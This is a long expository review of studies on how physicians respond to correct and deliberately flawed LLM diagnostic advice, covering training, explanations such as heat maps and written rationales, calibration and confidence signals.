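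The trial had no group without AI. Its registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists only two planned groups, both with GPT-4o. As in the mammography experiment, the drop in scores therefore combines the loss of correct advice with any harm from wrong advice. On the altered vignettes, the scores would be about 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. If the physicians would have scored 70% without AI, the loss of correct advice accounts for 15 of the 28 points and harm from wrong advice for the other 13. If they would have scored 57% without AI, the wrong advice did them no harm.

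The first trial, where similar physicians scored 42.6% without an LLM, cannot fill the gap because its scores are not comparable with those of the second. Comparing them therefore cannot show that even flawed advice beats none. According to the registration by Akhtar et al. (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the best final diagnosis earned two points in the first trial, about as much as one well-chosen supporting finding. In the second trial, MedPath gives 18 points for the best final diagnosis and one point for each correct finding. A physician who names the right disease but explains it badly would do poorly on the first scale and well on the second.

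### Why the raw and adjusted differences diverge

The trials report adjusted differences, which are not the same as the differences between the averages. In the first trial, the averages differ by 28.8 points (71.4 − 42.6), and the adjusted difference is 27.5. In the second, the averages differ by 11.6 points (84.9 − 73.3), and the adjusted difference is 14.0.

A raw difference between the two groups isolates the effect of the advice only if the groups are otherwise alike. An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that can account for other influences on the score, such as physicians' ability and case difficulty. Random assignment evens these out on average, but with only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily end up stronger.

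Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong diagnosticians score 90% with good advice and 76% with flawed advice, while weak ones score 70% and 56%. Flawed advice therefore lowers every physician's score by 14 points. If half the physicians given good advice are strong, that group averages 80%. If by chance 60% of those given flawed advice are strong, that group averages 68%. The raw difference is then 12 points, which understates the effect by 2. A chance imbalance like this would explain why adjustment widened the gap in the second trial.

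The adjustment makes a bigger difference to the time physicians took in the first trial. Those with GPT-4o spent an average of 31 seconds less per case before adjustment and 6 seconds less after it. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure ranges from 68 seconds less to 55 seconds more.

### What the two trials did not measure

Everyone in both trials had completed the training, so neither trial measured what the training achieved. The table shows the average scores and the missing groups. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

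| Physicians | No LLM | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with errors in half the vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first trial | 42.6% | 71.4% | Not tested |
| Trained, second trial | Not tested | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Untrained | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Both trials studied trained physicians. The first measured the effect of access to GPT-4o, and the second measured the effect of errors in its advice. To find the effect of training, researchers would also need to study untrained physicians.

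Accounts of the first trial often claim more than this. Its abstract says the result underscores "the critical need for AI education", and LUMS says the study suggests that access to AI tools alone is not sufficient, but nobody in the trial had access without training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise suggests, citing other recent work, that LLMs may help more when clinicians also receive AI literacy training.

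The argument for training seems to rest on a comparison with the earlier American trial, in which GPT-4 raised untrained physicians' scores by only 2 points. Andrew Parsons, one of the trial's investigators, said in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* that the results probably mean doctors need formal training in using AI. Trained physicians in Lahore then gained 27.5 points, which appears to confirm his view.

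The Lahore physicians had more room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without an LLM and the Americans 74%, but that doesn't fully explain their larger gain. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, and the physicians who used it closed about an eighth of that gap. In Lahore the gap was about 39 points (27.5 + 11.5), and the physicians closed 70% of it.

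Training may explain some of the larger gain in Lahore, but any of several other differences could have produced a larger gain without it. The Lahore trial used a newer model and took place more than a year later, when more doctors had presumably tried a chatbot. Physicians who found the vignettes hard may have been more willing to take advice. The comparison group in Lahore had just spent 20 hours learning to use a tool and then had to work without it, which may have hurt their performance.

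The second trial indicates that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from errors in the advice. If it had, the two groups would have scored about the same, and the confidence interval rules that out. It is unknown whether training gave partial protection. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, training halved the damage. If they would have lost 14, training had no effect, and if they would have lost only 7, it made the damage worse.

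Untrained physicians can lose less from wrong AI advice than trained ones because training can make doctors use AI more often as well as more carefully. Suppose that before training, half of physicians consult the AI, and wrong advice lowers their scores by 40 points, for an average loss of 20 points across all physicians. After training, 70% consult it and check it more carefully, so wrong advice lowers their scores by only 30 points. The average loss still rises to 21 points, even though the physicians who use the AI handle its errors better than before. The trained physicians would also gain more from correct advice, so the training could still be worthwhile.

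Familiarity with AI may also raise confidence without improving judgement. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* found that physicians with more past exposure to AI were more confident in their decisions and viewed AI decision support more favourably, and concluded that training is important. But confidence is useful only as far as the decisions are right, and doctors who already like AI are probably more likely to have sought it out.

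### Whether the result is automation bias

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias in *Trust or Verify?*, and their team's report of the second trial concludes that they found it. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note or another patient's laboratory result is also more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. On this view, the trial confirms the undisputed point that bad information leads to bad decisions, but provides no evidence of a bias specific to automation.

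The trial can't resolve this objection because no group received the same erroneous advice under a colleague's name. If physicians followed it less often when they thought it came from a colleague, the source would matter. The trial also measured only scores, which don't show how closely physicians examined the advice.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. They rated the advice labelled as AI as better in quality, and they were most accurate when the advice had that label and included marks on the image. All the advice was correct, however, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would also accept an AI's mistakes more readily than a radiologist's.

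Fluent wording may make an LLM's errors especially persuasive, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about the label, as far as this trial goes. Their objection doesn't change the practical finding that trained physicians given flawed advice did worse than those who weren't. But the label affects what a hospital should do next. If physicians accepted the errors because they didn't look closely, a course or a design that makes them look could help. If they looked but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong, telling them to be more critical of AI will achieve little, and they need a better source to check against or more medical knowledge.

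### Evidence on training itself

A brief search found no trial that randomly assigned clinicians to receive AI training or not and then compared how they handled correct and wrong AI advice, though such trials may exist. The LUMS team's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested signals about how far to trust each recommendation, but it again enrolled only physicians with AI training.

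The closest example in medical education is a pilot with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave the students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a diagnostic case in a web application. Students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

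Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. Students who did worst at first improved the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the ratings support. The students rated how much the AI had influenced them, so a student who changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI was correct to rate its influence as high. Feeling influenced was associated with both improvement and harm, so it was not a warning sign. The more telling result is that 26 students got worse even though they had all just heard a lecture on the limits of AI.

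The pilot offered the lecture to every student, so it can't show what the lecture contributed. It also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second attempt. Students with low first scores tend to do better the next time even without help, because some of them were unlucky the first time.

Rehearsing failures depends on clinicians learning from evidence that the AI is wrong, and some research suggests this is hard. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly labelled fictitious patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. All the patients were equally sensitive, and physicians could have discovered this because they treated one patient after another and saw the outcomes. According to the paper's subtitle, they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

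Part of the difficulty may be statistical. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients, whatever the AI's label, and a doctor treats ten patients with each label. About a quarter of the time, the treatment will happen to work for at least two more patients in the group labelled highly sensitive than in the other group, which will look to the doctor like support for the AI. Outcomes are even harder to interpret in real practice, because patients differ in many other ways and the doctor may never learn what happened to them. Training cases with known answers avoid most of this noise if the doctor sees the answer straight after her decision. Vinas and colleagues did not test that kind of practice, so their result is a reason to give clear feedback in training, but it is not evidence that training fails.

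Clinicians may also learn from using a tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians learned over time to avoid common mistakes before the AI flagged them. But a clinician could learn medicine from an AI's alerts without getting better at recognizing when the alerts are wrong.

A proper test of training would randomly assign clinicians to a course or no course, then give some in each group correct AI advice and others wrong advice. It would also record their answers before they saw the advice. Others in each group would work without AI, to show whether the course had simply made clinicians better diagnosticians.

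Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones in Lahore. The second trial, with 44 physicians, estimated the damage from wrong advice to within about 6 points either way. Adding 44 untrained physicians would let researchers compare the damage in the two groups, but because both estimates are uncertain, they would know the difference only to within about 8 points (5.7 × √2). They could miss a course that cut the damage from 14 points to 7. They would need roughly 240 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and more if they added groups without AI.

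A large hospital group that plans to train all its clinicians, but can't do so at once, could get close to that number without denying anyone training. It could randomly choose half of them to go first, then test everyone before the other half takes the course.

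## Explanations of individual recommendations

A clinician who knows that an AI system makes mistakes must still judge whether a given recommendation is wrong. An explanation, meaning information about why the system gave a particular output, should help her decide. But in several experiments, explanations mainly made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong.

### The main kinds of explanation

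Heat maps colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, most often a technique called Grad-CAM.

An image-reading network turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis such as melanoma would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. It weights each grid by the result, adds the grids together and lays the sum over the picture. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score falls.

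A heat map can show that a network's score for a mole depended on a ruler beside it, but not which feature of the mole affected the score, since the same patch lights up whether the network used the border or the colour. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* adds that Grad-CAM may highlight a broad region and miss the precise structure, while finer pixel-level maps are noisy and can change a lot after a tiny change to the image.

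Systems that work from measurements can list feature weights, estimates of how much each measurement raised or lowered the score. A sepsis alert might attribute most of a high score to the patient's lactate and a little to the heart rate. Many methods calculate these weights against a reference patient, so the weights depend on which reference is used. A heart rate of 95 raises the score if the reference is a healthy adult, but may lower it if the reference is the average patient in septic shock.

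Feature weights can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses both to explain how it marks brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. For each disruption, the local explanation shows which recorded signals contributed in the surrounding 60 seconds. The global explanation ranks the signals by their contribution across all recordings.

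Another kind of explanation retrieves similar past cases. Software reduces each image to a list of numbers and finds the library images whose numbers are closest to the new image's. In the experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the tool showed only images with the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction. Someone who sees several melanomas resembling a patient's mole doesn't learn whether the library also contains harmless moles that resemble it more.

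LLMs can explain a recommendation in ordinary language and cite sources, such as a guideline or a passage in the patient's record. The clinician can then check the AI's claims against these sources, but she has to open them, because a real document may not support the sentence that cites it.

### Why a plausible explanation may not be the real one

A written rationale may describe a mole accurately even though the features it mentions didn't influence the model's diagnosis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output, and a clinician can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it.

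Xu and colleagues used one model to diagnose from the image and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, to write a rationale afterwards, so the rationale could not show how the first model reached its answer. When that model misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the standard signs of melanoma, including an asymmetrical shape. It would presumably have justified the opposite diagnosis too.

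The problem remains when a single LLM gives both the answer and the reasons. Many LLMs generate intermediate text, known as chain of thought, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this text did not represent the process behind the answer, even though generating it can make answers more accurate. Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a smaller model.

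A rationale that points out a potassium level of 6.1 is useful to a doctor who had missed it, whether or not the potassium influenced the LLM's answer. Lack and colleagues therefore go too far for medicine when they conclude that developers and users should stop asking AI models for reasons. But doctors cannot trust an unfaithful explanation to reveal that a model is relying on something irrelevant, and detecting this is one of the main reasons to want explanations.

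### How explanations fail to stop errors

An explanation prevents an error only if the clinician reads it, spots that it doesn't fit the patient and rejects the AI's advice. For example, suppose an AI tool reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but its heat map highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film instead of the lungs. A radiologist who looks at the map can see that something is wrong and disregard the finding.

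Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it against the source. Doctors may be more careful than people searching the web, but they are also short of time. Lack and colleagues also cite research in which explanations raised trust even when their content was random.

The clinician may also read the explanation and find nothing wrong with it. If an AI tool mistakes an old scar for a tumour, its heat map will probably colour the scar, which is where a radiologist would expect to see colour. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with textual explanations, visual explanations, both or neither. When the AI was wrong, a correct explanation misled participants into agreeing with it.

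Clinicians may follow faulty AI advice even when the fault is visible. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and advice from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was elderly. The biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding heat maps did not significantly reduce this effect.

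Rejecting advice because its explanation is poor can be a mistake too. In *Fool Me Once?*, explanations with a lot of incorrect information harmed performance when the AI's finding was correct. A clinician who rejects every badly explained recommendation will avoid some over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### More acceptance or better judgement

An explanation can raise accuracy by making people more willing to accept all advice, if most of the advice is right, or by helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice. Only the second effect helps clinicians catch the AI's errors, but the two cannot be separated in a study that reports only final accuracy.

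*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of greater acceptance, although its 240 participants were recruited online in Germany and Austria and were not clinicians. They judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system based on photographs and technical specifications. The system was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

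| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

With the fullest display, participants followed correct advice about 10 points more often than with the overall advice alone, and wrong advice about 8 points more often. Accuracy rose by 5 points because three-quarters of the advice was correct. If participants accepted correct and wrong advice at the same rates but the AI were right only about 47% of the time, the gain would disappear. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any group in the table.

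Showing participants the separate conclusions raised acceptance only when those conclusions agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate correctness, but participants still treated it as proof. In a hospital, agreement between an X-ray and a blood test may be real evidence, so a doctor who finds it reassuring isn't necessarily making a mistake. To judge that, she would need to know how often her tool is right when the two agree.

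Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when 623 lay people tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images both with and without the AI's prediction, which was wrong for two images. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy with the AI's help.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
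| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing only a confidence score, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They would therefore lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the four displays could have been due to chance, but the extra harm from written rationales when the AI was wrong was statistically significant.

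According to Kraft and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists who saw local explanations, based on features of the image in question, were more accurate than those who saw global explanations, based on typical examples. The first group was also more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without being aware of it. Greater receptivity can raise accuracy by itself when the AI is usually right, so the gain doesn't establish that local explanations made radiologists better at catching errors.

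### Primary care physicians and specialists

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each image without a list of options. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong predictions hardly lowered their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points when the prediction came with a confidence score and about 18 when it came with a written rationale, but the difference could have been due to chance.

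Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study, suggests that physicians differed from lay people because an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, similarly reports that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians.

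This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time on their own had very few correct answers that the AI could have led them to change. Xu and colleagues also labelled participants deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, which was on average only 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time on every kind of case would get that label about three times in four.

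A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better support, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with written rationales (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), even when the AI was wrong. This is useful because a doctor who is unsure for good reason can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

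Explanations did somewhat better with specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was statistically significant, though it could again reflect greater acceptance.

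### Misleading explanations and medical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to see no explanation, correct AI explanations or misleading ones. The students, who had not yet begun their main clinical placements, answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, they were right 21% of the time with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones.

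The misleading explanations steered students towards particular wrong answers. In that group, 70% of wrong answers, or about 64% of all answers, were the option that the explanation promoted. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence equally, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. With correct explanations, students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but with misleading explanations this difference disappeared.

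Correct explanations in the trial helped students far less than they should have if students believed any fluent explanation. The questions may have been too hard. Students without explanations scored about as well as guessing would on five-option questions. When they were wrong, they 25% of the time chose the option that an explanation later promoted, as expected from random choice among the four wrong options. Clinicians who have their own views may respond very differently.

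No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the trial can't separate the harm done by the explanation from the harm done by the wrong answer. The researchers also wrote explanations that were either entirely right or entirely wrong. Solan notes that this may exaggerate the effect of real AI output. The published version was an unedited manuscript that may still contain errors.

### Explanations in a realistic task

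Kraft and colleagues tested AI explanations with eight sleep professionals, who each marked brief disruptions of sleep in about 12 hours of recordings, a task they did for a living. They worked without AI, with the AI's marks, or with the marks plus explanations. They received the AI's help either from the start or only after they had finished, as a check on their work.

When the AI checked finished work, adding explanations improved the median accuracy of individual marks by about 30% compared with unexplained AI marks. Explanations slowed the participants, but seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations because the participants were professionals who could check the recording for each marked disruption.

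The study had only eight participants. The version with explanations also displayed the AI's confidence and the cut-off it used to decide what to mark, which may account for some of the difference between the versions. One of the two standards for judging accuracy was the clinical standard used to train the AI, so a participant who simply accepted more of the AI's marks would probably have looked more accurate by that standard.

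### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians generally like explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 staff in intensive care, emergency departments and other wards. Forty-five (79%) said that understanding AI outputs increases their trust. The same number were concerned about over-reliance on AI, so at least 33 held both views.

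For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about tools that read chest X-rays. The interviewees wanted to know why the tool had flagged something, not how the whole algorithm worked. One radiologist considered heat maps and confidence levels the most useful information. She also said that radiologists had learned what the tool often gets wrong and recheck those findings, a skill that comes more from experience with the tool than from its explanations.

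None of this conflicts with the experiments, because trust and accuracy are different. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. A hospital may welcome that effect if its staff have been ignoring an accurate tool, but extra trust will make things worse if they already accept too much of the tool's advice. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 82 user studies had evaluated explanations. One reason they gave for the review was that the practical value of explanations still needs proving.

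### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations are most useful when checking them takes much less effort than redoing the task. An AI system might warn against a blood thinner because the patient once had a bleeding ulcer, and link to the note that records it. The doctor can open the note and confirm the ulcer in seconds. If a written rationale cites a mole's irregular border, she has to judge the border herself, which is a large part of the diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the signs cited in the rationales were rarely made up, but they were often ambiguous or only partly present.

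Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they had an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong outputs. Most other explanations did not have this selective effect. A contradiction is easy to spot because the reader doesn't need to look anything up.

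Confirming the facts in an explanation does not confirm its conclusion, though. Many of the misleading explanations in the student trial drew the wrong conclusion from accurate facts. A quick check also can't reveal what the explanation leaves out. For example, the warning about the ulcer may be accurate but omit that the patient has a mechanical heart valve, which makes stopping the blood thinner dangerous.

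A display that included evidence against the recommendation would make such omissions less likely. Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians a short rationale in routine cases, and showing them similar cases or conflicting features when their diagnosis differs from the AI's. They did not test this design. It would save reading time, but it would not help when the clinician and the AI made the same wrong diagnosis, because the extra evidence would appear only when they disagreed.

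## Telling clinicians how reliable the system is

Hospitals can also tell clinicians how reliable an AI system is without explaining how it reached a recommendation. They can report its overall accuracy, such as 90% on test cases, and provide documentation of where developers tested it and where it fails. They can also display a confidence value beside each output, such as an 80% chance that a nodule is cancerous. Only the confidence value is specific to the patient being treated, and it helps clinicians only if it is accurate and they know what it means.

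### Overall accuracy and the individual result

A tool can be right about most patients and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of people with a disease, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients, ten (1%) have the disease. The tool flags nine of those ten, but also 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only nine of its 108 positive results, or about 8%, are right.

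The same test does much better where the disease is more common, although its overall accuracy stays the same.

| Patients with the disease | Overall accuracy | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 90% | 79% | 95.5% |

In a screening clinic, where few patients have the disease, most alerts from a "90% accurate" tool may be false. A doctor who assumes that nine in ten alerts are right will overtreat patients, while one who checks each alert and dismisses most of them may be relying on the tool about the right amount.

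An LLM's reliability also depends on how difficult the case is. Suppose an LLM is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of difficult ones, and a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) contains four routine cases for each difficult one. The LLM scores 84%, but a doctor who consults it only on difficult cases gets the right answer from it 60% of the time. Mass General Brigham describes a comparison of 21 LLMs on 29 published cases, which assessed several stages of clinical reasoning, from listing possible diagnoses to managing treatment. Its researchers designed a score that reflects imbalances between the stages, because a simple average may hide weak areas.

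### The same accuracy from AI and from a familiar test

Doctors already use imperfect tests. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested whether 372 Danish primary care physicians would treat an AI result like any other test result with the same error rates. Each physician read six vignettes about possible urinary tract infections and estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. For some physicians the result came from a urine dipstick, and for others from a hypothetical AI tool with the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%).

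With those figures, a negative result should change a doctor's estimate more than a positive one. If she starts at 50%, a positive result should raise her estimate to 67% and a negative result should lower it to 25%. Physicians accounted for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded to positive AI results about as much as they should have, but too little to negative ones. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

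Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points in response to the dipstick and 10.9 points in response to the AI, which is 41% less. About a third of the physicians who saw the AI's results barely changed their estimates in most vignettes, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

Some caution about the AI may have been reasonable because its result partly repeated what physicians already knew. The tool used the patient's medical history, and the vignette had included part of that history. But this overlap would be a reason to discount positive and negative results alike. The physicians did pay some attention to the accuracy figures, since in a later part of the experiment they responded more strongly to positive results when the stated accuracy was higher.

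Physicians who used the AI's results tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it, while those who didn't use them were more likely to mention general scepticism or a lack of transparency. A sensitivity figure alone is unlikely to persuade a doctor who doubts the tool.

### Calibration

A confidence value is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, a hospital can group past outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If 200 outputs had a confidence of about 80%, about 160 should have been right. The check needs many cases with known answers. With only 50 outputs in the group, chance alone could put the observed accuracy about 11 points above or below 80%.

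A tool can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose it reports 80% confidence in its predictions for 200 adults and 100 children, and is right for 90% of the adults and 60% of the children. It is right for 240 of the 300 patients, or 80%, but its confidence is too low for adults and far too high for children.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a tool is informative. If 1% of patients have a disease, software that estimates every patient's risk at 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor decide whom to examine.

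A tool that is well calibrated where its developers tested it can be badly calibrated in a new hospital. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital had the disease, and the tool correctly gives patients with a certain kind of scan an 80% chance of having it. The scan raises the odds of disease from even to four to one, which multiplies them by four. At a new hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, the same kind of scan raises the odds from one to nine to four to nine, or a 31% chance, but the tool still displays 80%.

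The new hospital can correct for this if it knows how common the disease is among its patients and if the tool's input data are distributed the same way in both places, among sick patients and among healthy ones. The data may differ if the new hospital has a different scanner or sees patients at an earlier stage of illness. It then has to compare the tool's confidence with outcomes among its own patients, which it can do by running the tool in shadow mode before clinicians use it. It has to repeat this check because scanners and patients change.

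### What a confidence value means to the reader

Even a well-calibrated number can mislead a clinician who doesn't know what it measures. "80%" could be the chance that the patient has cancer, the chance that the tool's answer is right, or a score that the developer never meant as a probability.

*Is a score enough?* argues that radiologists will probably interpret the same score differently when it is not a probability. One may think a score of 2 or 3 usually justifies a biopsy, while another does not. The paper argues that most of these scores have no inherent meaning, except perhaps the lowest and highest, and that radiologists without clear guidance will make up their own interpretations.

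The radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong had used AI every day for four years, but still wanted to know how their tools calculated confidence scores. They also wanted to know the tools' sensitivity, specificity and limitations. One of the AI experts warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map points to the right place. A radiologist might see "92%" beside a coloured patch and think the number applies to the patch, when it applies to the diagnosis. The interviews did not measure how often anyone misread a score.

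Hospitals could remove some of the ambiguity by reporting the outcomes of earlier patients with the same score. "Of 100 patients here with this score, 12 had cancer" is easier to act on than "score: 7". Radiologists would then be working from the same estimate of risk, though they could still disagree about whether 12% justifies a biopsy.

### A trial of confidence signals in Lahore

The LUMS team that ran the earlier ChatGPT trials tested whether reliability information could keep physicians from following wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each judged six vignettes and could consult a ready-made ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

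One group in the trial saw only the AI's recommendations. Whenever the other group opened the panel with the AI's advice, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top and, below it, a numerical rating and a traffic light for that particular recommendation. The light rated the AI's advice, unlike the traffic-light alerts in Kenyan clinics, which rate the clinician's own decisions.

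According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

| Average confidence | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Red |
| At or above benchmark accuracy, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average about 82%, so the light is red. If the last rating is 80% instead, the average is about 88% and the light is orange. The light is green only if all three LLMs give a rating of 100%, and the panel still displays a standard safety warning.

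Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The scoring plan, as copied on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2026), gives the final diagnosis the same heavy weight as it had in the team's second trial.

This is encouraging, because the signal is easy to display and the physicians had already had AI training. For comparison, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier Lahore trial, although that trial used an older LLM and different physicians. But the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial also had 72 participants instead of the 50 planned in its registration. More participants normally make a result more reliable, but if early results had influenced the decision to keep recruiting, the evidence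 would be weaker than the confidence interval suggests.

An average gain also doesn't show whether physicians became better at telling good advice from bad. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes, physicians may have gained about 15 points on the three with wrong advice and nothing on the others. Or they may have gained 20 points on those with wrong advice and lost about 5 on the rest, because the warnings made them doubt correct advice. These two results would have very different consequences in a clinic where most of the AI's advice is right.

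### Which part of the signal helped

The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them worked. The light and the rating could point physicians to the planted errors. The benchmark figure was the same for every recommendation, so it could only make them more careful in general. To separate the effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the benchmark accuracy and one with only the case-specific signal.

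The colours also need explaining. With a benchmark accuracy of 85%, an average confidence of 84% produces a red light. If that confidence is well calibrated, such recommendations are still right 84% of the time, and a physician who takes red to mean "probably wrong" will reject a lot of good advice. If benchmark accuracy were 80%, the same recommendation would get an orange light. The numerical rating beside the light may prevent some of these mistakes.

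The researchers averaged three ratings to reduce the effect of poor calibration in any one LLM. This works when one LLM is overconfident and another is underconfident, but if all three are overconfident, too few recommendations get a red light.

### When the rating models make the same mistake

The errors that the researchers planted in the advice may be unusually easy for the rating LLMs to detect, because an LLM that could diagnose the case correctly could also detect that the altered advice was wrong. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 would then be rating its own mistakes, and the other two LLMs might have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

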